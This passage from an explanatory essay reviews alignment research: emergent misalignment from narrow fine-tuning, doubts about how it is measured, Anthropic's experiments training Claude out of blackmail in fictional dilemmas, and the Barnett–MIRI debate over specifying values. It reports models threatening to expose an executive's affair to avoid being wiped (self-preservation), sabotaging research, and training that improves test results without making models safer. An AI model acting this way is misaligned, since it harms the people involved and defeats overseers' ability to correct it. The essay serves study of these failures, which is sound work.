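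Harmless answers on other subjects would push w₀ back down, as disambiguating sentences changed which rule the RoBERTa classifiers followed. A real model has far more than two adjustable weights, and its internal features may make the broad trait easier or harder to learn than in this calculation. Tan and colleagues, citing Turner and colleagues, say only that models may generalise broadly because the broad solution is more "stable".

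Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by varying the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. They found no strong run that fit the training data equally well and behaved better on other subjects. The inoculated models suggest that a narrower solution exists but that changing the schedule is the wrong way to reach it. The team could also predict, from a model's activations before fine-tuning, which evaluation questions it would later answer badly, so how far bad behavior spreads depends partly on how the original model represents the questions.

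### Doubts about the measurements

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the broad misbehaviour but found it brittle. A few good examples seemed to undo it almost at once, but most of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers equalised the lengths without changing the meaning, they could make the same models misaligned and then aligned again repeatedly. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign that emergent misalignment has begun.

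*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes findings from 2026 that using a different judge or threshold to score the same answers substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment. Fine-tuning can also make a model look misaligned by making it less capable. The benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, alongside capability, coherence and refusals, and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one.

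These problems make any single percentage hard to interpret. They matter less for the comparisons in Tan and colleagues' experiments, which used the same scoring for models trained on insecure code, its secure counterpart and the inoculated version. But a difference in length or style between training sets could still explain part of a gap in scores.

### Training Claude on cases like the test

Anthropic ran into the opposite error when it tried to correct Claude. The company had tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the agent learns from company emails that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways to stop such misbehavior. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved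 in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

The researchers first had Claude generate many dilemmas similar to the test, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in training worked even less well.

Next, they kept the same kind of dilemma but improved the answers. They had the model generate these with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The new answers tended to explain why the assistant would not misbehave, whereas in the earlier ones it had often just passed up the chance to. The best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

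In the third dataset, a person asked for advice about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or escaping oversight, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. The AI itself faced no dilemmas. The table compares the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, with better reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
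| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people | 3 million | About 1% or less |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | Not stated | 19% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also did better on a separate automated audit, which looked for misbehaviour in a wider range of situations. Training on the test-like dilemmas did not improve the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it improves test results without making the model much safer.

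One explanation is that the test-like examples fit two lessons, "behave ethically" and "don't take the bait in this kind of story". The second lesson wouldn't help a model give good advice about somebody else's copyright dispute, so the model is less likely to learn it from the advice data.

But the datasets also differed in how their answers were produced. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice while consulting the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without the rewriting, training on advice left misbehaviour at 19%, barely below where it started. Rewriting the answers to the test-like dilemmas in the same way would show how much of the advantage came from the situation and how much from the quality of the answers.

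Kutasov and colleagues also tried roughly the reverse of inoculation, placing an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers. Inoculation weakens the effect of bad examples by adding an instruction that makes them less surprising. In this experiment the instruction made good examples more surprising, and misbehaviour fell further. Tan and colleagues' account would predict this result, though they did not test it themselves.

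### Documents, stories and the name Claude

Another set of experiments used invented documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well instead of conversations. The researchers trained a model on these, then gave it a modest amount of ordinary chat training. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. This model started from an earlier stage of training than the one in the table, so the two sets of percentages aren't comparable.

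The stories were not about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation with a user. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The benefits of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues trace the original failure to a gap in the training data. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. When it acted as an agent reading company email, it may have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the fiction it was trained on. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So it had to some extent learned how Claude behaves in a chat, while the developers wanted it to behave well in any role.

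Very small changes to the training data could broaden what a model learned. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety-training chats, scores on the dilemmas improved faster than before, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

The comparison between released models is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models also differ in many other ways, including size.

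These successes have not removed the problem. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had published their methods seven months earlier, and Anthropic had been using them in every released model since Opus 4.5.

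Removing bad examples is no more reliable than adding good ones. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied versions of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned only on example answers written by a teacher model. These versions were prone to blackmail in the same fictional scenario and were confused about the date. Deleting certain small sets of prompts from the training data left both traits in place, but having a different teacher answer those prompts removed both traits. Perhaps deletion took away only some of the evidence for each trait, while the new answers supplied evidence against it. Engels and Nanda don't yet know which features of the remaining data passed on the traits.

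### Is it enough to understand human values?

People were arguing about the gap between understanding and action long before chat models existed. One side reasoned that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what people want, so people could tell it to do what they meant. They thought a machine that took "make people happy" as an order to drug everyone would be too confused about the world to threaten anybody.

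An answer from 2013 distinguishes what a system knows from what it pursues. A powerful AI might correctly predict that its makers would be horrified by its plans, but that prediction would change its plans only if it already cared about its makers' wishes. The makers also couldn't wait for the AI to become wise enough to choose its own goals. They would have to write its goals at the start, while it was still too simple to understand them, using whatever signs of good behaviour they could think of. If one of those signs was slightly wrong, the makers would have built in a proxy, in the terms used here, and the finished system would understand the mistake but have no reason to correct it.

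Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that part of this assessment should change because of language models. He challenged the claim, emphasised by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that human values would be hard to specify in a form a machine could use because they are complex. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already judge whether an outcome was good about as well as people can. In principle, developers could connect such a judge to a system that searches for good outcomes.

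Barnett distinguished this from an AI that merely understands values, which might lie about its judgement or keep it to itself, whereas GPT-4 would give its judgement when asked. He argued that one part of the problem had turned out to be easier than MIRI expected. He did not argue that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that it would be easy to make an AI care.

Some people replied that MIRI had never expected otherwise. They said the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, and that nobody had doubted a very capable AI would understand them. Barnett agreed about understanding but maintained that specifying values had been a separate worry, which MIRI had discussed at length.

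Other critics disputed how much GPT-4's good judgement proves. Knowing to call for help when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, they argued, is far from having a concept that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as hard as it can. For example, making people smile is a harmless aim for a weak system but a terrible one if the system can rearrange faces. More complicated aims may fail in the same way, but less visibly. These critics also wanted a much higher standard than "pretty good".

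Part of the disagreement was over what "human values" means. Some participants used it for what people describe when asked about their values, while others used it for what people would want after far more knowledge and reflection than anyone has. GPT-4's answers are good evidence of what people say they value, but weak evidence of what they would want after that much reflection and learning.

### What the experiments add to the argument

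The 2013 argument assumed that developers would have to describe good behaviour to a system before it could understand the description. Language models reverse that order, because they learn a great deal about human values in pretraining, before developers train them to behave in any particular way. Developers still have to make the models act on what they have learned, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

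Emergent misalignment supports the older argument. The model with the trigger phrase behaved well whenever the phrase was absent, so its harmful answers did not come from a lack of ability. A few thousand examples were enough to change which behaviour it showed. The blackmail tests also support the argument, because models that chose blackmail often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the plan was ethically doubtful, then put their assigned goal first. As in some of AISI's hacking exercises, this suggests that the models used the intended concept but gave something else more weight.

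The first test-like dilemmas had only a modest effect, which also fits the older argument. The model could already explain why blackmail is wrong, but ten thousand examples of the right action reduced its misbehaviour by less than a third.

Inoculation gives Barnett's side some support. "Malicious" is hard to define, but the researchers could use it in a sentence without defining it. The model already understood the word precisely enough for that sentence to change what training taught it. The breadth of emergent misalignment may even be encouraging from this point of view. If harmful behaviour on many subjects changes together, good behaviour may too, and a developer might not have to teach each part of it separately.

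The advice experiment supports Barnett more strongly. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and rewrote the advice with access to the constitution, and training on those answers nearly eliminated misbehaviour in a model that had failed 22% of the time. Most of the knowledge needed for the repair already existed, but people still had to notice the failure, get the model to write out its judgement, and train the model on the result.

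The documents about the constitution gave mixed evidence on whether models that know the constitution act on it. Models that remembered more of it also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. But some had trained on more documents than others, which could have improved all three. During later reinforcement learning, recall of the constitution improved while the open-ended answers did not. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, so it could describe the intended character without fully adopting it.

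The remaining failures matter if models are held to a higher standard. In Qureshi's interview, Evans observes that if a billion people use a chatbot every month, a one-in-a-thousand chance of seriously misaligned behaviour affects a lot of them. If each person faced that chance once a month, that would be a million people a month. The best results on the Claude dilemmas were measured too coarsely to rule out such a rate.

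Barnett's critics expect problems when a system pursues its learned values much harder than it did in training, and none of these experiments tests that. Reinforcement learning that rewards results comes closest, because it strengthens whatever earns the reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training environments encouraged it.
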